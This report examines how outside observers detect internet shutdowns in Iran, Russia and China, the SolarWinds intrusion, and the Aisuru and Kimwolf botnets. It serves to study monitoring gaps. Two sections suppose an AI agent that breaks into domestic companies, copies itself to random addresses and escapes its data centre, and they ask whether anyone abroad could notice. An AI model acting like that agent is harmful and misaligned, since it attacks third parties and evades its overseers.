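- For telescope traffic, IODA removes packets that probably have forged senders and counts the different addresses that remain. The alarm goes off below 25 per cent of the seven-day median.

In a country that normally has 10,000 visible blocks, 6,000 responding blocks and 400 addresses sending to the telescope, the alarms would go off below 9,900, 4,800 and 100 respectively. The thresholds differ because routes hardly change from day to day, while telescope traffic varies a lot.

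These alarms respond to change. Once an outage has filled more than half of the comparison period, the median drops to the outage level. The routing alarm would therefore end after about 12 hours, and the other two after three and a half days, even if everyone were still offline.

Some alarms are false, so IODA's staff check them. They list an outage if they see a long, clear drop in two signals at once, or in one signal if an outside source confirms it. They also look at unrelated countries, because a simultaneous drop there would suggest a fault in IODA's own equipment.

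Timing helps to tell a shutdown from an accident. In *First Interdisciplinary, Longitudinal Study of Internet Shutdowns and Outages*, Bischof and colleagues compared 219 government shutdowns with 714 other outages from 2018 to 2021. Shutdowns were far more likely on days of protests, elections or coups, and they tended to start exactly on the hour. They also lasted longer and often began exactly one, two, three or four days after the previous one.

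### Iran moves away from withdrawing routes

In November 2019, during protests over fuel prices, Iran withdrew many of its routes. IODA's *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026) calls this the main method of the shutdown, which it dates from the evening of 16 November to the morning of 21 November. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) found that about 85 per cent of the address blocks allocated to Iran had a route before the shutdown and still did on 17 November, so something other than missing routes must have kept people offline at first. The share fell to 62.3 per cent by 20 November and 54.7 per cent a day later. IODA's signals also indicate that providers used different methods at different times.

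Iran imposed a curfew on mobile internet during the 2022 protests. According to Filterwatch's *IRAN* (2026), a joint analysis with IODA and others, the three largest mobile operators went offline from 4 p.m. until about midnight on 13 consecutive days, for a total of roughly 100 hours. Visible routes, ping responses and telescope traffic all fell each evening, while traffic on fixed lines increased. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found almost no change in the routes, but they took their snapshots at about 3:30 a.m. Iran time, after the curfew had ended for the night.

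In June 2025, during the war with Israel, Iran's traffic fell by as much as 97 per cent while its routes stayed almost unchanged. IODA and Filterwatch put the length of this shutdown at four days. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) gives about two weeks and a 90 per cent reduction, figures that seem to include the periods of heavy filtering around the shutdown. It also reports that the government's stated reason was to deter Israeli cyberattacks.

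Routes can stay in place while traffic is blocked because a route announcement only shows other networks where they can send packets. The state-owned Telecommunication Infrastructure Company (TIC), which carries most of Iran's international traffic, can keep announcing routes and discard the packets that arrive, and route collectors will record only the announcements.

Keeping the routes has two benefits for the government: it makes the routing table misleading, and it lets TIC admit approved users one by one. Madory (2026) points out in *From Stealth Blackout to Whitelisting* that withdrawing the routes would have made the whole country unreachable, including the people and services that the government wanted to keep online.

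### Four readings of 8 January 2026

Iran's next shutdown followed almost two weeks of economic protests that had turned into demands for regime change. Local disruptions began in late December, but they were too small to register in the national totals that Kentik, the network analysis company where Madory works, derives from flow records. Cloudflare's data showed one possible early sign. *What we know about Iran's Internet shutdown* (Belson, 2026) reports that HTTP/3, the newest version of the web's transfer protocol, had accounted for up to 40 per cent of requests from the mobile operator Irancell but fell to 5 per cent on the evening of 31 December. Before using such a shift as a warning, an analyst would need to know how often one occurs without a shutdown following.

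Iran's first step on 8 January was to withdraw nearly all its IPv6 routes. Madory dates the start of the withdrawal to 11:42 UTC, and Belson saw the announced IPv6 space down by 98.5 per cent at 11:50. Users probably noticed little, because IPv6 carried a small share of traffic. Belson put it at about 12 per cent of human-generated traffic, and Madory at less than 1 per cent of the volume entering Iran. The two companies measure different things, and neither observes all of Iran's traffic.

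The main shutdown came that evening, at about the time for which Reza Pahlavi, the exiled crown prince, had called people onto the streets.

| Monitor and signal | Start of main drop (UTC) | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| IODA, IPv4 routes | No comparable drop | About 98 per cent |
| IODA, pings | About 16:30 | About 3 per cent |
| Cloudflare Radar, traffic to its network | 16:30; down nearly 90 per cent by 17:00 | Effectively zero at 18:45; under 0.01 per cent of earlier peaks on 9 January |
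| Kentik, flow records | 16:30 | Almost nothing by 18:45 |
| NetBlocks, combined connectivity measure | Shortly after 16:30 | About 1 per cent in the following days |

The NetBlocks readings are from bne IntelliNews' *Iran cuts internet and telephone access nationwide amid protests* (2026) and CADE's *Iran experiences extended nationwide internet blackout* (2026). The monitors agree closely on the time of the shutdown. Madory gives the local time as 7 p.m., and Aceto and colleagues repeat this, but 16:30 UTC was 8 p.m. in Iran.

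The percentages differ because each has a different denominator. A block of 256 addresses can count as responding even when hardly anyone in it is online, so 3 per cent of blocks could respond while traffic was below a ten-thousandth of its normal level. NetBlocks combines several kinds of data into one number, which makes its figure harder to check. Aceto and colleagues note that NetBlocks also shared no evidence for its claim that web access was heavily filtered after the shutdown, though crowdsourced tests by another project, OONI, supported the claim.

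The routing alarm should also have gone off, since 98 per cent is below IODA's threshold of 99. Aceto and colleagues also mention a drop of about 12 per cent in visible blocks at around 19:00 UTC, when TIC disconnected from several foreign networks. From either reading alone, an observer would have inferred a moderate fault, although some 90 million people in the country had just lost their connection.

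The end of the shutdown is harder to date than its beginning. Aceto and colleagues put it at 18 January, when several monitors recorded a short-lived recovery, but Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka put it at 25 January. IODA detected telescope traffic from Iran again on 24 January and ping responses two or three days later. Much of the web was still blocked then, and traffic in late January was about a quarter of its former level.

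### Three million machines that did not exist

Madory writes in *Internet and Airstrikes* that Iran disconnected again on 28 February, within hours of the first American and Israeli airstrikes. IODA dates the cut to about 07:00 UTC. NetBlocks reported connectivity at 4 per cent of normal, and at 1 per cent a day later. Cloudflare's traffic from Iran fell below 0.1 per cent of its earlier maximum. The shutdown lasted until 26 May. Madory writes in *Iran's Internet Blackout* that by mid-April it was already the longest national shutdown since Libya's in 2011.

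Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka date the start to 1 March because they used daily data from the scanner Censys. Censys keeps machines in its listings for up to 72 hours after they stop responding. On 1 March it still listed 3.4 million machines, although 99.1 per cent of them were already awaiting removal. The raw total did not collapse until 2 March, so anyone relying on it would have dated the shutdown two days late.

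The same data were even more misleading after service returned. Censys had listed about 935,000 machines in Iran before the January shutdown, but it listed around 3.3 million after each of the two restorations. Almost all the extra machines were listed for a single service, which devices normally use to find printers and other equipment on a local network.

To find out what these machines were, the two researchers queried every address in 20 blocks. At four of their five vantage points, about 93 per cent of the addresses replied, but only some 2 per cent answered an ordinary web request. Every reply was the same 46 bytes. Most of the reserved addresses in each block, which cannot belong to a machine, also replied. The researchers concluded that equipment at Iran's international gateway was generating the replies. They do not say whether anyone meant to deceive scanners, but the replies misled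 them for three months of data.

A third error came from machines that seemed to have stayed online during the shutdown. Some belonged to networks that databases locate in Iran but whose traffic never passes through the country's gateways. For example, almost all routes to the hosting company ArvanCloud led through its facilities abroad.

The restoration left hardly any trace in the routing data. On 26 May the share of test addresses that answered jumped from about 2 to 10.5 per cent within about 18 hours, while the share of blocks with a route rose by 0.2 percentage points. Traffic peaked that day at 40 per cent of the year's maximum, according to Cloudflare (2026).

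### What outsiders could learn about the crackdown

Outsiders knew within hours that Iran was offline, and they had good evidence that someone had ordered it. Between 7 and 16 January, the state telecom network, commercial providers and mobile operators each lost between 94 and 99 per cent of their visible machines. Separately run networks are unlikely to fail together by accident. According to Capacity, the authorities had not formally acknowledged ordering the shutdown when the first reports appeared. The authorities later defended it as a security measure and blamed foreign influence for the unrest.

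The data also gave some indication of who was still connected. On 13 January Madory noticed a daily pattern in traffic to TIC's own network, which normally receives little, and attributed it to approved users whose connections ran through TIC. During the second shutdown, he could see the remaining traffic change as the government acted against people who shared their access. Kayhan Life's *Iran Internet Shutdown ‘Near-Total’, Says Monitoring Group* (2026) reports that NetBlocks' director told Reuters in January that the authorities might be using the remaining connections to follow events or publish their own account.

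Traffic measurements could not show how many people the security forces killed or arrested. Amnesty International's *Iran* (2026) accused the authorities of cutting the connection to hide the extent of the violations, and CPJ's *Iran’s internet blackout tightens information chokehold amid spreading protests* (2026) reported similar suspicions among journalists and rights advocates. The timing is consistent with this motive, but also with an attempt to stop protesters from organising. The authorities may have had both motives, and network data cannot distinguish between them.

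Outsiders could not observe Iran's domestic network, the National Information Network, either. When Madory helped map it in 2012, using servers inside the country, its services ran on private addresses like those in a home network, which nobody abroad can reach. Filterwatch reported that the authorities also shut this network down in January, along with landlines and mobile phones. IODA could not have measured that without devices in Iran, and running one could put a volunteer in serious danger. Its staff inferred from a partial recovery of Google searches that the government was restoring access to approved services.

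Aceto and colleagues point out that most of the monitors are American or depend on American funding. IODA and Cloudflare also both use routing data from RouteViews and RIPE NCC, so their agreement about routing is weaker evidence than the agreement between Cloudflare's and Kentik's traffic data, which come from separate sources.

### Russia: filters close to the user

Iran can cut its internet connection to the rest of the world from one place because it has only two international gateways, TIC and a smaller academic network. Libya's internet was similarly centralized in 2011, with two submarine cables and one dominant state-owned network. Russia, however, has thousands of providers with many links abroad, so its government put the controls inside the providers' networks. Since November 2019, a law has required operators to install filtering devices, known by the Russian abbreviation TSPU,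 which the regulator Roskomnadzor manages remotely. The bill's sponsors presented it as protection in case foreign powers cut Russia off from the internet, and cited the 2018 US cyber strategy.

In a 2022 study, Diwen Xue and colleagues found more than a million Russian addresses behind the filtering devices. In about 70 per cent of cases, the device was within two hops of the user. A filter that close to the user can block traffic between two Russian networks, which no probe from abroad would reveal, whereas a filter at the border affects only traffic that crosses it and can be tested by sending packets in from abroad.

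From May 2025, Russian regions repeatedly switched off mobile internet, and the monitoring project Na Svyazi counted more than 2,000 shutdowns in July alone. Officials said that Ukrainian drones used the mobile network to navigate. Ukraine had reportedly steered drones through Russian mobile networks when it attacked air bases on 1 June, but critics said that many shutdowns affected regions far from the fighting. In September the government introduced a list of Russian services that, like Iran's approved services, would keep working during a shutdown.

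Cuts like these are hard to detect from abroad. Mobile operators typically put many phones behind a few shared addresses, which may keep answering pings while the phones in one region are offline. A regional cut also rarely removes a fifth of a large country's responding blocks, the drop that triggers IODA's national ping alarm. IODA also has regional signals, but Na Svyazi relied heavily on reports from people in the affected areas.

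Internet scans and public certificate logs have lost coverage for other reasons. After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, more than 45 per cent of the Russian government domains that Reethika Ramesh and colleagues tested refused visitors from most other countries. This was a sensible defence against heavy attacks by foreign volunteers, but researchers scanning from abroad can no longer tell whether a site is down or blocking them. Russia also set up its own certificate authority that year, when sanctions made it hard for banks and others to renew their foreign certificates. The main browsers do not recognise this authority, so its certificates need not appear in the public logs.

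In June 2025 Cloudflare reported that Russian internet providers were letting through only the first 16 kilobytes of anything a user requested from a site behind Cloudflare's network. Since then, a fall in Russian traffic on Cloudflare Radar may reflect throttling, websites moving to Russian hosting companies, or an outage.

### China: filtering at the border and reports to the state

China's filtering system, the Great Firewall, works mainly by interfering with individual connections. It answers DNS queries for banned names with false addresses, and it sends forged packets that make both ends close the connection. Older studies cited by Dainotti and colleagues found most of the filters in networks that connect directly to foreign ones, though some were up to 13 routers inside the country.

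This equipment reacts to traffic from either direction, so people outside China can study it. On 20 August 2025 it broke encrypted web connections between China and the rest of the world for 74 minutes, starting at 00:34 Beijing time. GFW Report, a group that researches Chinese censorship, found that forged packets were ending every connection on port 443, which nearly all encrypted websites use, while other common ports still worked. The packets did not match those of any filtering device the group knew, so it concluded that the device was either new or in an unusual or misconfigured state. The group could not say why this happened. Routes and pings do not depend on port 443, so IODA's signals should have stayed normal.

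Measurement from outside can show how the filters treat a connection, but it reveals little about the organisations that run them. Much of what outsiders know about those organisations comes from a September 2025 leak of more than 500 gigabytes of internal material from Geedge Networks, a company linked to the Great Firewall's designers.

China also controls who may learn about flaws and attacks. Since September 2021, companies have had to report vulnerabilities in their own products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of discovering them. Researchers may not publish details before a fix is available unless the authorities agree, and they may not pass unpublished flaws to anyone abroad except the product's maker. A separate rule, in force since November 2025, requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents within one hour, and most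 other operators within four. These reports go to regulators and the police. The Cybersecurity Law also requires anyone who publishes information about vulnerabilities, malware or attacks to follow state rules.

The stated aim is to get flaws fixed before criminals can use them and to coordinate the response to large incidents. Neither aim is unique to China. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act also obliges manufacturers to report flaws to authorities quickly, but only those that attackers are already exploiting, whereas China's rule covers flaws that nobody has exploited yet. A 2023 Atlantic Council report by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how the ministry's database passes these flaws on to bodies that include an arm of the Ministry of State Security, which conducts espionage. Microsoft had suggested in 2022 that the rule might explain why Chinese state hackers were using more unknown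 flaws, but this is an inference from timing, and the hackers may simply have improved.

The rules probably also make researchers more cautious. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud told the Apache foundation about Log4Shell, a flaw in the foundation's logging software, which a large part of the world's servers used. Reporting a flaw to the software's maintainer is normal practice, but according to Chinese media, the ministry then suspended its information-sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not informed the ministry promptly.

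### An AI incident inside a closed network

If an AI agent ran on a domestic model in a domestic data centre and broke into companies in the same country, BGP routes would not change. An agent that selects its targets might never send traffic to a network telescope. Domestic resolvers would answer its DNS queries, and their operators may not contribute to any passive DNS service that foreigners can search. Cloudflare would have a record only if one of the connections crossed its network. The model provider's logs could show what happened, but the provider is subject to its own government's authority.

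Such an incident becomes visible abroad when its traffic or effects cross the border, for example when the agent rents a foreign server, downloads software from a foreign archive, attacks a company with offices elsewhere, or copies itself to random addresses. If a shutdown cut the country off, an agent that depends on a model abroad would stop, as the botnet's machines in Egypt did, while one that carries its model with it could continue, as the computers infected with Conficker did.

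Even traffic that does cross the border would be hard to interpret. China and Russia exchange enormous amounts of data with the rest of the world, and a few thousand connections from an AI agent would look like any other automated traffic. They would stand out more in a country that is almost completely offline, but a filter can also produce millions of replies from machines that do not exist, as Iran's gateway did. Without a foreign victim or a leak, signals intelligence may be the only way left to see inside, and few states have it. The country's own government would know within hours if the victim noticed the intrusion and followed the reporting rules, but those rules do not require the government to tell anyone abroad.

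## SolarWinds, 2020: what state signals intelligence sees and cannot share

Signals intelligence is a state's interception of foreign communications. The services that collect it can tap international cables and break into foreign computers, so they can see things no researcher can. Yet in 2020 Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR, spent months inside US government networks before anyone understood what was happening. FireEye, a private security company, discovered the campaign while investigating a break-in to its own systems.

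### A backdoor in a trusted update

The Texas company SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that large organisations use to manage their networks. GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, dates the first break-in at SolarWinds to as early as January 2019. The intruders first put test code into Orion. In February 2020 they started adding a backdoor, which SolarWinds unknowingly distributed in updates that customers could download from late March to early June.

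The update came from the real supplier through the usual channel. The backdoor stayed inactive for about two weeks after installation, then collected information about the network and contacted the attackers, who decided whether to go further. SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received the backdoor and that the attackers exploited fewer than 100 of them. Brandon Wales, then acting director of CISA, called the larger group "exposed" and the smaller one "compromised" in his Senate testimony, *Understanding and Responding to the SolarWinds Supply Chain Attack* (Wales, 2021). Nine federal agencies were among the compromised. Wales also said that the attackers had got into some victims' Microsoft Office 365 accounts before the backdoor existed, by a route investigators had not found.

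FireEye found the first evidence in November 2020. According to its chief executive, Kevin Mandia, an employee's account had a second phone registered for logging in, and the employee told a colleague who called that he had not registered it. FireEye traced the intrusion to its Orion server and reverse-engineered the software. It announced its own breach on 8 December and the backdoor in Orion on 13 December. CISA ordered civilian agencies to disconnect Orion the same day, and within 72 hours every agency that reported using an affected version had disconnected it.

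Kim Zetter reported in *Wired* in 2023 that in late May 2020 the US Justice Department had already noticed unusual traffic from a server running a trial version of Orion. Outside investigators and SolarWinds looked into it but did not find the backdoor, so the department had detected the intrusion without being able to identify it.

### Why EINSTEIN raised no alarm

EINSTEIN is a set of sensors at the edge of US civilian agencies' networks. EINSTEIN 1 keeps flow records, EINSTEIN 2 detects intrusions, and EINSTEIN 3 Accelerated blocks them, according to a letter from CISA (2021) to Senator Ron Wyden. The second and third rely on known signs of an attack, such as a malicious address or domain name. Nobody had yet reported the domain that the backdoor contacted, so the sensors had nothing to match. CISA also applied machine learning to traffic at two internet providers, without success. It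 said EINSTEIN 2 could no longer inspect enough traffic because so much of it was encrypted.

The sensors were also in the wrong place to detect much of the operation. They could not observe intruders moving between machines inside an agency. When the attackers read e-mail in Microsoft's cloud, their connections went to Microsoft and did not have to pass the agency's sensors.

Wales defended EINSTEIN at the hearing, saying, according to MeriTalk, that no intrusion detection system had caught the attack and that FireEye had not used one to find it. That is a fair answer to the charge that EINSTEIN was unusually bad, but a much simpler measure would have worked. SolarWinds' chief executive had told Wyden's office that Orion servers had no need to contact unknown machines on the internet. CISA agreed that a firewall blocking all their outgoing connections would have neutralised the backdoor,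 and it had seen this happen on victims' networks. As with Amazon's hijacked routes, the system's owner could use a rule that an outside observer could not have written.

EINSTEIN 1's flow records became useful once investigators knew what to look for. CISA searched them for contacts with the attackers' servers and identified agencies that might have been compromised. Some agencies lacked other records. Of the 23 civilian agencies in GAO's survey, 11 had kept enough telemetry to reconstruct 180 days of activity in their cloud systems, six had not, and the rest gave no clear answer or said the question did not apply.

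### Victims' names in stored DNS lookups

Outsiders could identify many exposed organisations without access to their networks. The attackers ran the name server for avsvmcloud.com, so an infected machine could send them information by looking up a name under that domain. The backdoor, which FireEye called SUNBURST, encoded the internal name of the victim's network and put it at the front of the name it looked up. Terms such as "appsync-api" and "us-west-2" in the middle made the full name look like an address in Amazon's cloud.

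Passive DNS services had stored many of these lookups. DomainTools, which sells such data, first recorded the domain on 27 February 2020, 290 days before FireEye's announcement. After the announcement, RedDrip Team, a research group at the Chinese company QiAnXin, worked out the encoding and published a script to reverse it, as Truesec explains. Prevasio's *Sunburst Backdoor, Part II* (2020) listed victims online by 17 December, and another company, Zetalytics, then supplied more lookups. Security firms' published lists included Cisco, Intel and Nvidia, according to Security Affairs.

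Most of the decoded names broke off after about 15 characters. Netresec's *Reassembling Victim Domain Fragments from SUNBURST DNS* joined the pieces using the infected machine's identifier, which each lookup also contained. Netresec pointed out that national CERTs usually have passive DNS data and could use the names to warn victims in their countries.

A name on these lists showed only that an organisation was exposed. Netresec's *Finding Targeted SUNBURST Victims with pDNS* reported that a single bit in the lookup changed once the attackers had selected a victim for the next stage. *Twenty-three SUNBURST Targets Identified*, also from Netresec, used this bit to identify 23 organisations, including Palo Alto Networks and a Virginia state agency, both confirmed victims. Passive DNS covers only some resolvers, so an organisation missing from the list could still have been targeted. The names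 could also be misleading. One of the 23 was "nsanet.local", which Netresec marked as not belonging to the US National Security Agency.

These methods worked within days, but only after FireEye had supplied the domain. FireEye, Microsoft and the domain registrar GoDaddy then took over the domain and made it return an address that caused SUNBURST to shut itself down, much as Hutchins's domain had stopped WannaCry. This did not remove attackers from networks where they had already installed other software.

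### The blind spot that the NSA described

General Paul Nakasone, then head of the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, testified to the Senate on 25 March 2021 about SolarWinds and a Chinese campaign against Microsoft Exchange email servers. "We can't see all of the dots," he said, rejecting the idea that his agencies had failed to connect them (hearing transcript, *To Receive Testimony on United States Special Operations Command*, Senate Armed Services Committee, 2021).

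Nakasone's explanation was that foreign attackers now rent servers inside the United States. CyberScoop's *US lacks visibility into digital espionage at home, NSA boss says* notes that the NSA generally may not operate domestically or monitor private American networks. FireEye had found that the SolarWinds attackers mostly used IP addresses in the same country as the victim. If an American agency's server contacted a rented server in Ohio, for example, both ends of the connection were in the United States. The attackers had to connect to that server from abroad, but they could route the connection through other rented machines. Nakasone added that companies faced legal barriers and disincentives to reporting intrusions to the government.

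Nakasone did not ask the committee to let the NSA operate at home, and said that its responsibilities were "rightly" outside the country. The blind spot is only part of the explanation. The FBI can get court orders for servers in the United States, although Nakasone argued that attackers could be gone before a warrant arrived. EINSTEIN was already recording agencies' traffic but did not detect the attack. The SVR must have planned and run the operation largely from abroad, where the NSA is allowed to collect intelligence. It is not publicly known whether the NSA picked up any sign of the operation there.

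### What official documents and leaks reveal about collection

A 2014 report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, is the best official account of how the NSA uses internet cables in the United States. It describes Upstream, a programme under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. An analyst chooses a selector used by a foreigner abroad, such as an e-mail address. The government orders a company that runs part of the internet's backbone to help. Equipment on the backbone filters out traffic that appears to be purely domestic, searches the rest for the selector, and passes the matches to the NSA.

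The government collected more than 250 million internet communications a year under Section 702, according to a 2011 court opinion that it later declassified. About 9 per cent came from Upstream, and the rest came directly from companies that provide services such as e-mail. Upstream, as officially described, resembles EINSTEIN in that someone has to know beforehand what to search for.

Documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden suggest a use closer to network defence. *The New York Times* and ProPublica drew on them to report in 2015 that the Justice Department had secretly allowed the NSA in 2012 to search cables in the United States for signs of foreign hacking, including addresses and "cybersignatures", patterns typical of a particular attack. The NSA could use only those it could link to foreign governments, though it wanted permission to go further. That rule would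 not have covered an attack by an AI agent that no government had sent.

Other countries tap cables as well. A British parliamentary committee confirmed in 2015 that GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, intercepts communications in bulk from a small percentage of the links that make up the internet. According to Snowden's documents, the only source on this point, GCHQ stored content for three days and connection data for 30. A German federal court ruled in 2018 that the country's foreign intelligence service could continue to tap the large internet exchange in Frankfurt. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand share much of their signals intelligence under a 1946 agreement, which the British and American governments published in 2010. Some agencies also buy flow records from companies.

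### Section 702 in late 2026

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection has continued. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains that the law allows collection until a special court's yearly approval of the programme expires. The current approval dates from March 2026 and expires on 17 March 2027. McDaniel (2026), in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, reported that companies still have to hand over data, though some lawmakers feared that the companies would challenge this in court. In November the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected.

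Congress had still not renewed Section 702 by early December. The House voted 235 to 191 in April to extend it to April 2029, but in June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the bill, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. Supporters want to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill. Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026) reports that the administration wants the renewal passed before January, when a Democratic majority that would probably demand stronger warrant rules takes over.

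The argument over warrants is about searches for Americans' communications in data the government collected while targeting foreigners. *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, a critical commentary in Homeland Security News Wire, cites press reports of an unpublished ruling that faulted agencies for using filtering tools to search for Americans without recording the searches.

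A warrant requirement could also affect the hunt for victims of hacking. When an analyst searches the data for an American hospital's address to see whether foreign hackers have attacked it, that counts as a search for an American. The FBI reported up to 3.4 million such searches in the year to November 2021. About 1.9 million of the search terms related to possible victims of foreign attempts to break into critical infrastructure. A reform amendment that failed on a tied House vote in 2024 would have exempted some searches for known attack signatures from the warrant rule, so requiring warrants and finding victims are at least partly compatible.

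### Why the data stay secret, and how findings get out

Intelligence data are the hardest to share of all the telemetry in the cases so far. The other side can learn from a published intercept which cable, account or machine has been compromised, and can close that access within a day. Agencies withhold intercepts to prevent this, which intelligence officials call protecting sources and methods. The law also restricts the use and distribution of citizens' communications, which the data may contain. A partner service that supplied an item can usually veto its release.

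These limits apply within governments too. GAO found that sharing information between US agencies after SolarWinds was often slow and difficult. SC Media's *Statutory restrictions hindered federal response to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange* attributes part of the problem to legal restrictions.

Findings reach the public mainly in three forms, which differ in how much an outsider can check.

| Form | Example | What outsiders can check |
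|---|---|---|
| Joint advisory with technical details | US agencies' advisories on the SVR's methods, 2020–2021 | Network owners can search their own logs for the listed addresses, domains and files |
| Declassified attribution | The White House's naming of the SVR on 15 April 2021 | Usually little beyond the published reasons |
| Private tip | FBI warnings to the Democratic National Committee from September 2015 | Only the recipient can check, if the tip is specific enough |

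US agencies took four months to attribute the SolarWinds attack. They said on 5 January 2021 that the attackers were "likely Russian in origin" and named the SVR in April. Governments can attribute attacks much faster. DDoS attacks hit Ukrainian banks and the defence ministry on 15 February 2022, and three days later the White House blamed Russian military intelligence. An official said that the United States had seen the agency's known infrastructure sending large amounts of traffic to Ukrainian addresses. With an invasion apparently imminent, the administration evidently thought the warning was worth revealing some of what it could see.

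### Who would warn the world about an AI incident abroad?

An intelligence service could well be the first outsider to learn of an AI incident in a closed country. Even if an agent's traffic never left a domestic data centre, engineers would message one another about its escape and managers would call officials. A service with access to their phones or computers might know within hours. The Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported in 2018 that the Dutch service AIVD had broken into the network of a Russian hacking group in 2014, and into a security camera in its building. The AIVD reportedly watched the group attack the US State Department and warned the Americans while the attack was under way. The Dutch government has not confirmed the story, which rests on unnamed sources. Western governments later identified the group as part of the SVR, the service behind SolarWinds.

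SolarWinds shows how unreliable such access is. As far as the public knows, no intelligence service watching the SVR warned of the operation, which lasted more than a year. An unplanned AI incident would be even harder to anticipate, because a service would have no attack orders to intercept and no known attacker's addresses to monitor.

A service that did find out might have good reasons to keep quiet. It would lose its access by publishing, and that access might be its only way of learning about the next incident, which could be worse. It might also want to use the weakness the agent had exploited, or its government might not want to invite questions about incidents at home. It would have more reason to speak if the agent was spreading across borders, since its own country would then be at risk. Even then, it could privately warn only domestic companies.

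People the government warned might not believe it. When the FBI called the Democratic National Committee in 2015 about the same Russian group, the technician who answered was not sure the caller worked for the FBI, and the party's leaders did not learn of the intrusion for about seven months. In December 2014 the FBI blamed North Korea for an attack on Sony Pictures but withheld some of its evidence to protect sources and methods, and many security experts were unconvinced. In December 2020 President Trump publicly suggested that China might have been behind SolarWinds, a day after his secretary of state had blamed Russia.

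Scepticism is sometimes justified. In February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, played intercepted conversations between Iraqi officers to the UN Security Council as evidence that Iraq was hiding banned weapons. Inspectors later found no stockpiles. The recordings were presumably genuine but had been misinterpreted.

An intelligence service could largely avoid the problem of trust by releasing evidence that others can check, as FireEye did with the domain name. Companies could then search their logs, and passive DNS providers could search their archives, without knowing how anyone had learned of the domain. This would work for an AI agent that contacted machines abroad. If the agent never contacted any, the best evidence might be an intercepted message between two engineers, and outsiders would have to trust the service's account of it.

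## Aisuru and Kimwolf, 2025–2026: botnets measured mainly by private companies

Private companies, like intelligence services, hold telemetry that outsiders cannot inspect. Researchers could reconstruct Mirai in 2017 because an academic telescope had recorded its scans and several companies had shared their logs. In 2025 Aisuru and Kimwolf, two botnets descended from Mirai, carried out attacks up to 50 times as large as the 2016 attack on Brian Krebs's website. Almost all published figures about these botnets come from companies, many of which sell protection against such attacks.

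### Infection through rented home connections

Aisuru appeared in 2024 and, like Mirai, infected routers, cameras and video recorders that were reachable from the internet. Kimwolf split from Aisuru in August 2025, according to CyberScoop, though KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that someone used Aisuru to start it in October. Kimwolf mostly infected cheap Android TV boxes, which normally sit behind a home router that blocks incoming connections.

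Kimwolf got past the router through residential proxy networks. These services rent out home internet connections, so a customer's traffic seems to come from a household. The household often doesn't know, because the proxy software arrives inside a phone app or comes preinstalled on a TV box. A weakness in several of these services let customers reach other devices in the same home, and many TV boxes accepted commands from anyone who could reach them.

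KrebsOnSecurity (2026) describes how Benjamin Brundage, a student in New York State and founder of the security firm Synthient, worked this out. He found that new infections matched the addresses that IPIDEA, a Chinese company with apparently the largest proxy network, was offering for rent. After one attempt to shut down Kimwolf's control servers, he saw the botnet grow back from almost nothing to two million devices in a couple of days. On 17 December 2025 he warned 11 proxy providers. IPIDEA blamed an old test module and had fixed the vulnerability by 28 December. Another provider, Oxylabs, also changed its systems but said it had no evidence that Kimwolf had used its network.

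Public instruments can record very little of this kind of infection. The attacker connects to the proxy company, which relays the connection into a home network, where neither telescopes nor internet-wide scanners can observe it. Synthient observed some of the attempts because its honeypots received them through IPIDEA's network.

### How each company measured the botnets

Cloudflare knows about the attacks because it absorbs them for its customers. In *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report*, Yoachimik and Pacheco (2025) counted 2,867 Aisuru attacks since the start of the year, the largest of which reached 29.7 terabits per second (Tbps). An attack in November reached 31.4 Tbps and lasted 35 seconds. Cloudflare announced it the following February (Paganini, 2026, *Record-breaking 31.4 Tbps DDoS attack hits in November 2025, stopped by Cloudflare*). A company in this position can measure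 an attack's size and duration, but infected devices that stay idle or attack someone else's customers don't appear in its logs. Yoachimik and Pacheco estimated that Aisuru had 1 to 4 million devices but didn't explain how they arrived at the range.

Lumen, a US company that runs a large internet backbone and rents out servers, can observe which machines contact each other. In *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint*, the US Defense Department investigator Peterson (2026) recounts that a Lumen employee noticed known Kimwolf servers communicating with a server on Lumen's own premises in December 2025. Flow records are enough to show this, although the affidavit doesn't name the data. The server was Kimwolf's controller, and Peterson used a search warrant to obtain its source code, attack logs and login records. Briefly's *Researchers Null-Route Over 550 Kimwolf and Aisuru Botnet Command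 Servers* reports that Lumen's researchers had been blocking traffic to the botnets' controllers since early October.

Synthient tracked Kimwolf through the proxy services that sold its connections. In *A Broken System Fueling Botnets*, it reported about 12 million IP addresses a week but estimated that they belonged to just over 2 million devices. XLab, a laboratory of the Chinese security company QiAnXin, tracked the malware and its controllers, and warned that the 2.7 million addresses it counted did not represent 2.7 million devices. People switch off infected TV boxes at night, so no single count includes all of them.

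The US Justice Department gave a lower figure in a statement reprinted in Alaska Native News' *Canadian man arrested by international authorities, charged with administrating KimWolf DDoS botnet* (2026). The highest figure comes from a draft e-mail attributed to the man accused of running Kimwolf, who complained that Peterson's estimate was too low.

| Source of the estimate | Botnet | Devices |
|---|---|---|
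| Cloudflare, in Yoachimik and Pacheco | Aisuru | 1 to 4 million |
| XLab, in KrebsOnSecurity | Kimwolf | At least 1.8 million |
| Synthient | Kimwolf | More than 2 million |
| US Justice Department, in Alaska Native News | Kimwolf | More than 1 million |
| The alleged operator, in Peterson | Kimwolf | 36.6 million |

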